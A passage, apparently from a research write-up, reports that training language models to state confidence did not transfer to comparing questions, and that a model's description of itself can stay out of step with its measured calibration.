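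Training also failed to carry over between two ways of expressing confidence. Models that learned to state a number for one answer got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and vice versa. Training on both tasks lowered the error to 0.15 in medicine and law and 0.13 for misconceptions, which was still worse than before training. In Llama 3.1 70B, the joint training improved the stated numbers but produced slightly worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

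If skill at one confidence task doesn't transfer to a closely related one, it probably won't transfer to general self-description. After this training, GPT-4.1-mini could still describe itself as overconfident at mathematics, although its calibration error there had dropped to 0.06. A developer who wanted both the answers and the self-description to be right could train calibration first, measure it on subjects outside the training, and then write the documents or prompt describing the result.
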